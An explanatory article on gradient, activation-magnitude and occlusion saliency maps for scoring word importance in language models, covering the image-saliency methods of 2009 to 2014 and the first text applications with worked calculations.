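# Gradient and activation-magnitude saliency for word importance in language models

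## What a word-importance score is and what it is computed from

A word-importance score estimates how much one word in a text matters to the output of a neural network that reads it. The scores for all the words form a saliency map, which software usually displays as a heat map over the text. Researchers also call these scores attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses that term in a narrow sense, in which an attribution divides a single prediction among the features of a single input. A saliency map therefore describes one prediction, and a different text needs a new map.

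Suppose a developer trains a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and it correctly labels "This sequel is dull" negative. The developer wants to know which words produced that label. The model may have relied on "dull", as a person would. But if most reviews of sequels in the training data were negative, it may have relied on "sequel" instead, and it would then give a negative label even to a review that praises a sequel. Importance scores are meant to distinguish these two cases, which the label alone cannot do.

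### From text to a class score

A program first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the example, every word can count as one token, but a rare word might become three or four, and the word's score then has to combine the scores of those tokens. A language model works on numbers, so it holds a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In BERT-Base, a language model Google released in 2018, each embedding has 768 numbers.

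The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-Base. BERT and most later language models are transformers, in which each layer updates the vector at every position using information from other positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a running sum, with each layer adding to the vector it receives. A token's vector at an inner layer is called its hidden state. By the middle of the network, the hidden state for "dull" also carries information about "sequel", so a score computed from it applies to a position in the text and only loosely to the word there.

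A small final network at the top of the model turns hidden states into an answer. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) describes the usual arrangement for classification, in which this network reads one vector that represents the whole input. The vector is that of a special token added to the text or, in generative models, that of the last token. The network outputs one number per label, called a class score or logit, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the class scores are 2.0 for "negative" and −1.0 for "positive", the probability of "negative" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^−1.0), or about 0.95. A model that generates text does the same with its whole vocabulary as the set of labels, so each score is for a possible next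 token.

Anyone who computes an importance score for a prediction has to choose which of these outputs to explain. Sarpong and Commey use the class score before softmax. But the probability of "negative" depends on both class scores, so a word can raise it purely by lowering the score for "positive". A map of the "negative" class score would not mark that word. One remedy is to explain a comparison between the classes. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the answers HIGH and LOW, so a positive score marks a prompt token that pushed the model towards HIGH.

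### Gradients and the backward pass

The derivative of a function of one variable is the slope of its graph, or how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. A function of several variables has one such slope for each input, called a partial derivative, which describes the effect of changing that input while the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. A class score is a function of every number in every embedding, so for a 200-token review in BERT-Base, which uses 768 numbers per embedding, the gradient contains 200 × 768 = 153,600 partial derivatives.

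One could estimate them by nudging each number in turn and running the model again, at a cost of 153,600 extra runs. The backward pass, or backpropagation, obtains all of them at once. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through a small case:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

The forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values: the logarithm is 0.693, the product is 10 and the sine is −0.959, so y = 11.652. The backward pass starts at y and works towards the inputs. It multiplies the slopes of the operations along each route, then adds the products from all routes to the same input. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and through the product, with slope 5, so its partial derivative is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product, with slope 2, and through the subtracted sine, with slope −cos(5) =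 −0.284, so its partial derivative is 1.716. Raising x₁ by 0.01 would raise y by about 0.055. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and one would still be enough with 153,600 inputs.

According to the survey, computing a gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. In both estimates, the multiple does not grow with the number of inputs. The method needs more memory, because the backward pass uses values stored during the forward pass. Training a network uses the same procedure to compute how an error changes with the network's weights, whereas a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and shows how an output changes with the input.

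### Three ways to score a word

The first way is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to a word's embedding. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did this for image pixels in 2013. For text, the gradient is a vector of 768 numbers per token, and a further calculation, such as taking the vector's length, reduces it to one score.

Activation magnitude takes less computation than gradient saliency and measures importance by the size of the numbers inside the network. Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, score a token by the length of its hidden state at the eighth layer of BERT-Base, which is the square root of the sum of its 768 squared values. For the question "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" they report 21.98 for "prime", 21.41 for "minister" and 21.40 for "Canada". The preposition "of" scores 21.38,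 so the margin between content words and function words is thin. The formula contains no class score, so a token gets the same score whether the developer asks about "negative" or "positive". Ghosh and colleagues measured it in a model with no classification task. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that transformers concentrate large activations in a small set of coordinates that depend little on the input, so a few coordinates may account for much of the length.

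Occlusion is the most direct of the three. One removes or masks a word, runs the model again, and takes the drop in the class score as the word's importance:

score of word i = S(full text) − S(text without word i).

If the class score for "negative" is 2.0 for the full review and 0.4 with "dull" masked, "dull" scores 1.6. A score below zero means that the word lowered the class score. Unlike the other two methods, occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. However, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason rather than because the word was important. The result also depends on how much one removes at a time. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli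 and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey squares of various sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

| Method | What it measures | Passes for a text of n words | Passes for 200 words | Tied to a chosen output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation magnitude | Size of values inside the network | 1 forward | 1 | No |
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the word's embedding | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | Yes |
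| Occlusion | Change in output without the word | n + 1 forward | 201 | Yes |

These differences matter a good deal for long prompts, large models and thousands of texts, but hardly at all for one short review. *ABLE* (2026), which builds profiles of language models from their attribution scores, uses a gradient method partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

### Sensitivity and contribution

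The three methods can rank the same words differently even when they are computed correctly, because "how much a word matters" has more than one meaning. Suppose a class score is S = 3a + b, where a and b are input numbers, with a = 0 and b = 2. The partial derivatives are 3 for a and 1 for b, so a small increase in a raises the score three times as much as the same increase in b. But because a is zero, the current score of 2 comes entirely from b, and setting b to zero would reduce the score to 0.

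Bastings and Filippova, following a 2019 chapter by Ancona and colleagues, propose separating these two notions. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Saliency, as they use the term, is the effect each input word has on the prediction actually made. Contribution is a less confusing name for it, since people use "saliency map" for scores of both kinds. In their scheme, the plain gradient measures sensitivity, and the gradient multiplied by the input measures contribution, which is 3 × 0 = 0 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b. Occlusion gives the same two numbers here. Ancona and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper that occlusion and the four gradient-based methods they compared give the same scores when the model is linear, as this one is. Deep networks are generally not linear, and the methods give different scores for them.

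The same 2017 paper gives an example in which two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow into a capital C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The next dollar would earn more in the second investment, because its slope is larger. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. A developer who asks which words made the model say "negative" is asking about contribution, which corresponds to these dollar amounts. One who asks where a slight change to the text would most easily change the output is asking about sensitivity, which corresponds to the slopes.

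Measuring an input's contribution requires deciding what counts as its absence. The calculation above treats zero as absence. If the reference point were instead a = 1 and b = 0, the score there would be 3, and the drop from 3 to the actual 2 would divide into −3 for a and +2 for b. The input a, which contributed nothing when the reference was zero, would then have the larger influence. For words, the options include a vector of zeros, a mask token and deletion, and none is obviously right. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions because of choices like these, and they ask researchers to report the reference along with the map.

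Activation magnitude measures neither quantity. In the linear example, it would compare the sizes of a and b, which are 0 and 2, and rank b first. This happens to agree with contribution. But it would also rank b first for S = 3a + 0b with a = 1 and b = 2, where b has no effect on the score. The size of a value does not show how the rest of the network uses it, so any claim that size tracks importance needs evidence about the particular model.

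### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can be judged on its faithfulness or its plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. If the review model relies on "sequel", a map that highlights "dull" is plausible but unfaithful, and a developer who trusts it will leave the fault in place. The developer needs the map that highlights "sequel", even though it looks odd. Bastings and Filippova point out that a developer wants to understand and perhaps improve a model, which need not agree with human intuition. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations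 can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

People cannot judge whether a map is faithful to the model's reasoning just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. A map can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although none of the maps would reflect the model's reasoning.

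Ghosh and colleagues support their activation scores by pointing out that content words rank highest, which is evidence that the scores are plausible to readers. In "Who is the president of France?" the question mark ranked second, ahead of "France", and they explained it as the pivotal element of inquiry. Readers can explain almost any ranking after the fact, which is a good reason to want tests that don't depend on their judgment. Such tests are indirect because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the scores with it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful to the model's reasoning in every case, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

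### Words that act together

Even faithful scores for individual words cannot express how the words work together. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, compare "the movie is fascinating", where one adjective determines the sentiment, with "the movie is not fascinating", where "not" and "fascinating" determine it together. The same problem arises in a product. If S = a × b, with a = 1 and b = 1, removing either input takes the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion credits each input with 1, and the credits add up to twice the score. Ancona and colleagues attribute this to having only one score per input, which leaves no room to record how inputs combine. Sun and colleagues describe several methods that score pairs of words, but a text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, far more than a person can take in from a heat map.

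## Gradient saliency maps for images, 2009 to 2014

Gradient saliency is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers took partial derivatives of small neural networks to find which input variables mattered, a practice known as sensitivity analysis. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists applications in medical diagnosis, ecology and the prediction of which chemicals cause mutations. Analysts averaged the derivatives over every example in a data set to get one score per variable for the whole model. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, warn that the variables need a common scale first. For instance, the derivative with respect to a length in metres is a thousand times the derivative with respect to the same length in millimetres. Images avoid this problem because pixels already share a scale.

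The term "saliency map" also predates its use for photographs. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, trained a network on 64 brain scans to predict how often people were moving their eyes. They defined the saliency of a voxel, a three-dimensional pixel, as the change in the network's training error when that voxel is removed. Retraining the network without each of the 34,863 voxels in turn was impractical, so they estimated the change from derivatives. The map highlighted the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same scans. It described the network's behaviour over all 64 scans, so it could not explain the prediction for any one of them.

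### Explaining units and explaining decisions

Two papers from 2009 used gradients in ways that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman later combined. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a single unit inside a network responds to. They searched for the input x that makes the unit's activation h as large as possible:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

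The search starts from random pixels. At each step it computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels a little along it, and rescales the image to the fixed length ρ. Without that limit, increasing the contrast might be enough to raise the activation. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts on networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. For some third-layer units in the digit networks, the search produced shapes resembling digits. When the researchers enlarged the natural image patches from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one pattern. The method describes a unit in general and does not use any particular photograph.

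Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained a classifier's decision on a particular input. For a classifier with two classes, the explanation at input x₀ is ∇p(x₀), the gradient of the positive class's probability p at that point. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much.

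In one experiment, Baehrens and colleagues explained the decisions of a classifier that told handwritten twos from eights. The explanation for a two often marked the blank places where extra strokes would turn it into an eight. These pixels contained no ink, so the map showed sensitivity, in the sense of the previous section, and not the strokes that made the digit a two. Because the classifier gave no probabilities, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate its labels and took the gradients from that. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the test digits.

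Their chemistry experiment came closer to a test of the method because the gradients could be compared with known chemistry. They described each of 6,512 compounds by how many times it contained each of 142 molecular substructures, trained a model on 2,000 of the compounds to predict which cause mutations, and computed gradients for the rest. Of ten substructures that chemists knew to promote mutations, nine had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative gradients. The epoxide group raised the predicted probability for most compounds but not for steroids, where its gradients were just below zero. This matched a finding from the 1980s that the epoxide group does not promote mutations when it is part of a steroid. An average over the data set would have hidden this exception, which is a good argument for explaining decisions individually.

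Baehrens and colleagues also reported that the gradient can fail at the centre of a cluster of examples. The probability of the cluster's class can reach its maximum there, which makes the gradient zero for every input, including the ones that define the cluster. Second derivatives can help at an isolated peak, but not where the probability is flat over a region. This problem, called saturation, affects every later method that uses the plain gradient.

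### Projecting activations back to the image

In 2012 a convolutional network won by a wide margin in the annual ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Such a network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A ReLU, the function max(0, x), then sets negative values to zero. Max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

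Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran these operations in reverse to see which part of an image had caused a given activation. Their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, starts with one activation and sets the rest of its layer to zero. It returns each value to the position that held the maximum during the forward pass, which Zeiler and Fergus record in a "switch". It then applies a ReLU and filters the result with the convolutional network's own filters, flipped. Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives a sketch of the structure that activated the unit. The sketches showed that one feature map in the fifth layer was responding to grass in the background of the nine image patches that activated it most strongly, which otherwise seemed to have little in common.

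In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus introduced a form of occlusion in which they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the prediction became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the class depended on a dog. These are a few chosen examples, but they are evidence against reading importance directly from activation magnitude, since the output was not most sensitive where the activations were largest.

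### The map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman

A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the gradient for one image, as Baehrens and colleagues had, and applied it to a deep convolutional network. The network had 1,000 classes, and they had trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

They begin with a linear model, in which the score of class c for an image I is

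S_c(I) = w_cᵀ I + b_c.

Here I is the image written as a single list of pixel values, w_c holds one weight per value, and b_c is a constant. They take the magnitude of a weight as the importance of its pixel. This measures the class score's sensitivity to the pixel rather than the pixel's contribution to the score. Each pixel also has the same importance in every image, since a linear model has only one set of weights per class.

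The class score of a deep network is far from linear. But near a particular image I₀, a linear function can approximate it, just as a tangent approximates a curve near the point where they touch. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀ I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The weights w are now the gradient, and they change from image to image. Suppose an image has two pixels and the score is S = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The partial derivatives are 5 and 2, so the approximation is 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 10. At x₁ = 2.1 and x₂ = 5.1, it gives 10.70, and the true score is 10.71. With both pixels at zero, it gives −10, and the true score is 0. The gradient therefore describes the effect of small changes to the image well but is a poor guide to the effect of blacking out part of it.

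For a grey-scale image, the saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in magnitude:

M_ij = max_c |w_h(i,j,c)|,

where c now stands for the colour channel and h(i,j,c) is the position in w of that channel of the pixel in row i and column j. If the three derivatives are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel scores 0.7. The minus sign disappears, so the map cannot show that more green would have lowered the class score.

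Taking the maximum is one way to reduce a pixel's three derivatives, one per colour channel, to a single number. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) treats this reduction as a choice of norm, and the choice can change how pixels rank. A pixel with derivatives 0.7, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 under the maximum, but below it under the L2 norm (the ordinary length of a vector), which gives 0.7 and 1.04. The effect is limited with only three numbers per pixel, but a token in BERT-Base has 768. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) notes that early papers on text and images had already settled on different norms.

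Computing a map takes one backward pass, but Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps to produce each one they published. This followed a common practice in classification of running the network on ten versions of each photograph. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, used crops from the four corners and the centre, each with its mirror image. Averaging makes the published maps somewhat less noisy than a single gradient would be.

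Simonyan and colleagues interpret a bright pixel as one that needs to change least to affect the class score most. This follows from the definition of a derivative. If one pixel has a derivative of 5 and another 0.5, raising the score by 1 takes a change of about 0.2 in the first and about 2 in the second. They also expect such pixels to lie on the object, which is an empirical guess. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) objects that a gradient map of a rooster shows which pixels to change to make the image look more or less like a rooster to the model, not which pixels were pivotal in the decision.

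### Class scores or probabilities

The paper also contains a second kind of picture, a class image, which shows what the network associates with a class in general. Simonyan and colleagues made these by Erhan and colleagues' method, starting from a blank image and searching for

arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

The second term penalises large pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score for S_c rather than the class probability, because the search could raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The image might then show the absence of other classes more than the presence of the chosen one. They also tried using probabilities, but the images were less distinct.

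They also used the raw score for saliency maps, so those maps do not mark pixels that affect a class's probability only by changing another class's score. The probability gradients of Baehrens and colleagues include that effect.

### How the gradient differs from DeconvNet

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that DeconvNet performs almost the same calculation as the backward pass, which one can check for each type of layer.

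In a convolutional layer, the gradient and DeconvNet's backward pass are identical. For example, if a filter with weights 2 and 3 slides over a row of three pixels, its outputs are y₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and y₂ = 2x₂ + 3x₃. The middle pixel, x₂, affects y₁ with weight 3 and y₂ with weight 2, so its gradient is 3 times the backward signal at y₁ plus 2 times the backward signal at y₂. This applies the filter's weights in reverse order, as DeconvNet does by flipping the filter.

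Backpropagation and DeconvNet also handle max-pooling the same way. If a region holds the values 1, 4, 2 and 3, only the 4 reaches the next layer, and a slight change to any of the others has no effect. The backward pass sends the whole signal to the position of the 4, as does DeconvNet's switch.

The gradient and DeconvNet differ in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU. The gradient passes the signal back only if the unit's input was positive during the forward pass. DeconvNet passes it back only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the unit's input. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed a third rule, guided backpropagation, which passes the signal back only if both the input and the signal are positive.

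| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an input of 2 and a signal of −3, the unit was active and was lowering the class score. The gradient keeps that information, but DeconvNet discards it. With an input of −1 and a signal of 3, the unit was off, so changing its input slightly would not have affected anything above it, yet DeconvNet still passes the 3 down. Only the gradient rule computes a true derivative of the network's output. It can also start from any unit, including the class scores in the final layer, which is why Simonyan and colleagues describe the gradient method as a generalisation of DeconvNet.

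The two modified rules, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, produce much cleaner maps than the plain gradient, and for some years this looked like an advantage. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) tested all three on a photograph of a tabby cat with VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014. They computed maps for the predicted class and for other classes chosen at random. The DeconvNet and guided maps stayed almost the same across classes, whereas the plain gradient map was noisy but changed greatly with the class.

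Nie and colleagues also proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. With max-pooling added, DeconvNet does much the same. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the sharp outline of a cat in such a map comes from the photograph and can mislead viewers about what the network has learned. Researchers later used randomisation tests to check other methods for the same fault. The plain gradient is more faithful than guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, at least in its response to the chosen class.

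### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects. The 2013 ImageNet contest included a localisation task, in which an entry made five guesses per photograph, each with a label and a box. A photograph counted as an error unless one guess had the right label and a box that overlapped the true one by at least half.

A saliency map may light up only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so drawing a box around the brightest pixels would often cut the animal off at the neck. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the map only as a starting point:

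1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency, the brightest 5%, as a sample of the object's colours.
2. They took the pixels below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background's colours.
3. GraphCut, an existing segmentation algorithm, divided the whole image into object and background using the two colour samples.
4. They kept the largest connected piece of the object and drew a box around it.

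They repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes. The top-5 error was 46.4%. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists only one other entry, the winner, OverFeat, with an error of 29.9%. According to *Integrated Recognition, Localization and Detection* (2013), OverFeat had learned to predict object boundaries. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on labels alone, without bounding boxes. Their 2012 entry, which did learn from boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

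The 2013 entry beat the supervised 2012 system without using any boxes, but a rough calculation suggests that the improvement came from better object recognition and that the saliency boxes were, at best, about as good as the supervised ones. The 2013 network missed the right label in 17.7% of images, which counted as localisation errors whatever the map showed. If the localisation entry used the same five labels, the remaining 28.7 points of error come from bad boxes, in about 35% of correctly labelled images. For 2012, slides from the same group, Oxford VGG, give a classification error of 27.0%, and the same calculation attributes bad boxes to about 32% of correctly labelled images. The calculation is rough partly because the better classifier may also have recognised objects that were harder to box.

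That would still be a respectable result for a network trained without bounding boxes. It shows that high gradients tend to fall on or near the object. However, GraphCut also contributed to the result, and Simonyan and colleagues reported no comparison with a simple guess, such as a box in the middle of the picture.

The localisation task tests a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network's reasoning, because it rewards agreement with a person's idea of where the object is. Suppose a network recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water, so GraphCut would segment the water and the contest would count the box as wrong. A map that always highlighted the boat would score better but would hide the network's reliance on water. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square came closer to testing faithfulness, because it changed the image and measured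 how the output changed.

### What the method takes from images

The derivation assumes that each input can change by a small amount. A pixel's brightness can go from 120 to 121 and the result is still a photograph, so the derivative describes a change that could occur. The assumption fit less well in the earlier chemistry experiment by Baehrens and colleagues, since no molecule contains 1.01 epoxide groups. It fits words even less well, and researchers who applied gradients to text from 2014 onwards had to work with embeddings, most of whose possible values correspond to no word.

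Image saliency maps also rely on the viewer to overlook noise, and Nie and colleagues found gradient maps to be noisy. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that a single pixel is very small and means little by itself. A viewer sees a cloud of bright dots in roughly the shape of a dog and disregards the strays. In a sentence, each score belongs to a separate word, so a reader is likely to take a stray high score on "of" at face value.

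Every image reaches the network at the same size. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes crops of 224 × 224 pixels, so every map has 50,176 scores. A threshold at the 95% quantile therefore always leaves about 2,500 pixels, which is plenty for estimating an object's colours, whereas the same threshold would leave one word of a 20-word sentence.

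## The first gradient saliency maps for text, 2014 to 2016

A word enters a language model as an index, its position in the vocabulary. If "dull" is word 4,817, there is no word 4,817.01, and word 4,818 may be unrelated. As Bansal, Belanger and McCallum (2016) point out in *Ask the GRU*, the derivative of an output with respect to a discrete index is not well defined. Researchers therefore take the gradient with respect to the word's embedding, the earliest stage at which the network represents the word as numbers that can vary smoothly.

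This produces one partial derivative for every dimension of the embedding, but a reader wants one number per word. The networks that researchers explained this way from 2014 to 2016 had embeddings of 10 to 1,000 dimensions, and large models today have several thousand. Colour images pose the same problem on a smaller scale, with three derivatives per pixel, and Tixier (2017) compares embedding dimensions to colour channels in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*. Unlike a colour channel, though, a single embedding dimension usually has no meaning that anyone can name. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) gives this as the reason for combining the derivatives into one score.

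The gradient is computed for each position in the text, not for each vocabulary entry. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same embedding, but the network uses them differently, so their gradients and scores differ.

### A network for summarising film reviews

Six months after Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps for images, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied the method to film reviews in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*. That December, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) added a derivation for individual words and a stronger baseline in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They wanted to summarise a review by picking out the sentences that mattered most to a classifier's prediction.

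Their network has two levels. At the sentence level, it looks up a 10-dimensional embedding for each word. Six filters then slide along the sentence, each covering five words at a time and producing a row of numbers. Because sentences differ in length, the network keeps only the four largest values in each row, which is called k-max pooling. For example, keeping the two largest values of 3, 1, 5 and 2 leaves 3 and 5. Finally, tanh squeezes the values into the range from −1 to 1 to give the sentence embedding.

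The document level repeats these steps with sentences in place of words. Fifteen filters, each spanning five sentences, slide along the sentence embeddings, and the network keeps the two largest values from each filter. A softmax classifier uses the resulting 30 numbers to compute the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" for the whole review. Because the word-level filters run within each sentence separately, a sentence can affect the prediction only through its own embedding, and the gradient with respect to that embedding yields a score for the sentence.

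### The derivative with respect to a word

To get one number per word, Denil and colleagues went one step further back than the embedding. They describe each word by a column of indicators, one for each of the 29,493 words in the vocabulary. The indicator of the word that is present is 1 and all the others are 0, which is known as a one-hot vector. The embedding of the word at position i is then a sum over the vocabulary:

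e_i = I_1i w_1 + I_2i w_2 + … + I_Vi w_V,

where w_j is the embedding of vocabulary word j, I_ji is its indicator at position i, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With one indicator at 1 and the rest at 0, the sum is just the embedding of the word that is there. But the formula also works for fractions, and so the output has a derivative with respect to each indicator.

The indicator I_ji affects the output only through e_i, and raising it adds a little of w_j to e_i. If δ_i is the gradient with respect to e_i, the chain rule gives

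∂L/∂I_ji = δ_i · w_j,

where L is the quantity to explain. For the word that is present, w_j is its own embedding, so its score is the dot product of gradient and embedding. This is the method that researchers now call gradient times input. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) describe it in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* as the gradient of the "hot" entry.

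Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient there is (1, −0.5). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. Raising the word's indicator from 1 to 1.01 scales the embedding to (2.02, 1.01), and L rises by about 0.015. Lowering the indicator to 0 replaces the embedding with zeros, and by linear extrapolation L would fall by 1.5. Gradient times input therefore estimates the effect of occlusion with a zero vector. The estimate is exact if L is linear between the two points but can be far off if L curves.

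The derivation avoids Bansal and colleagues' objection by letting the indicators vary continuously, although a text cannot contain 1.01 of a word. Denil and colleagues nevertheless kept Simonyan and colleagues' interpretation for pixels, in which a large derivative marks a word that needs to change least to affect the score most. This interpretation fits words poorly because a slightly stretched embedding usually does not correspond to any word.

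Denil and colleagues score a sentence in the same way, by taking the dot product of its embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. To justify this, they imagine a dictionary with an entry for every possible sentence, so that each sentence has a one-hot vector, as a word does. In practice, they run the backward pass only as far as the sentence embeddings, then rank the sentences by the absolute value of their scores and extract the top few.

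### The inverted label

Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of a class score. Denil and colleagues took the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and deliberately computed it with the wrong label. If the network predicted "negative", they computed the loss with the label "positive". They explain only that this choice induces the greatest loss, but the derivative of the loss shows why it helps.

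The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for a single text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Lerma and Lucas (2023) work out its derivative with respect to each class score in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*:

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − t_c.

Here z_c is the score of class c, p_c is its probability, and the target t_c is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. If the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 and the label is also "negative", the derivatives are −0.05 for the "negative" score and 0.05 for the "positive" score. At a probability of 0.9999, they are −0.0001 and 0.0001. A network that is confident and right has almost no loss left to reduce, so every word's gradient is close to zero. If the label is inverted to "positive", the derivatives at 0.95 become 0.95 and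 −0.95, which are 19 times as large.

However, inverting the label does not change the ranking of words or sentences within a review. With two classes, the derivatives for the two scores always have equal size and opposite signs, so the gradient of the loss at any embedding is

∇L = (p_neg − t_neg)(∇z_neg − ∇z_pos).

The second factor depends on the word, but the first is the same for the whole review. The first factor is −0.05 with the true label and 0.95 with the inverted one, so both labels rank the words in the same order by absolute value. The inverted label protects the scores from rounding errors and makes them easier to compare between reviews. With more than two classes, a researcher would have to choose which wrong label to use, and that could affect the ranking.

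With the inverted label, the sign of a score also has a clear meaning. A word with a positive dot product increases the loss for "positive", and so supports the prediction of "negative". Denil and colleagues discarded the sign by taking absolute values, so a sentence praising the acting in a hostile review can rank as high as one condemning the plot if it affects the two class scores strongly enough.

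### Testing the extracted sentences

Nobody had marked the important sentences in the reviews, so Denil and colleagues devised a test that needed no human judges. They used 50,000 labelled reviews from the film site IMDB, half for training and half for testing. They trained a second classifier on the full text of the training reviews, using a Naive Bayes model, which adds up evidence from individual words and ignores their order. They then gave it only the sentences extracted from each test review and measured how often it still predicted the right label.

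They compared their method with three baselines. The first extracted sentences at random. The second applied the same saliency method to a shallow network, which adds up pretrained word2vec embeddings and classifies the sum. The third kept the first and last sentences of each review.

| Sentences kept | Convolutional network | Shallow network | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 82.74% | 81.98% | 79.79% |
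| Top fifth | 82.84% | 79.70% | 73.20% |
| Two per review | 81.71% | 80.39% | 74.48% |

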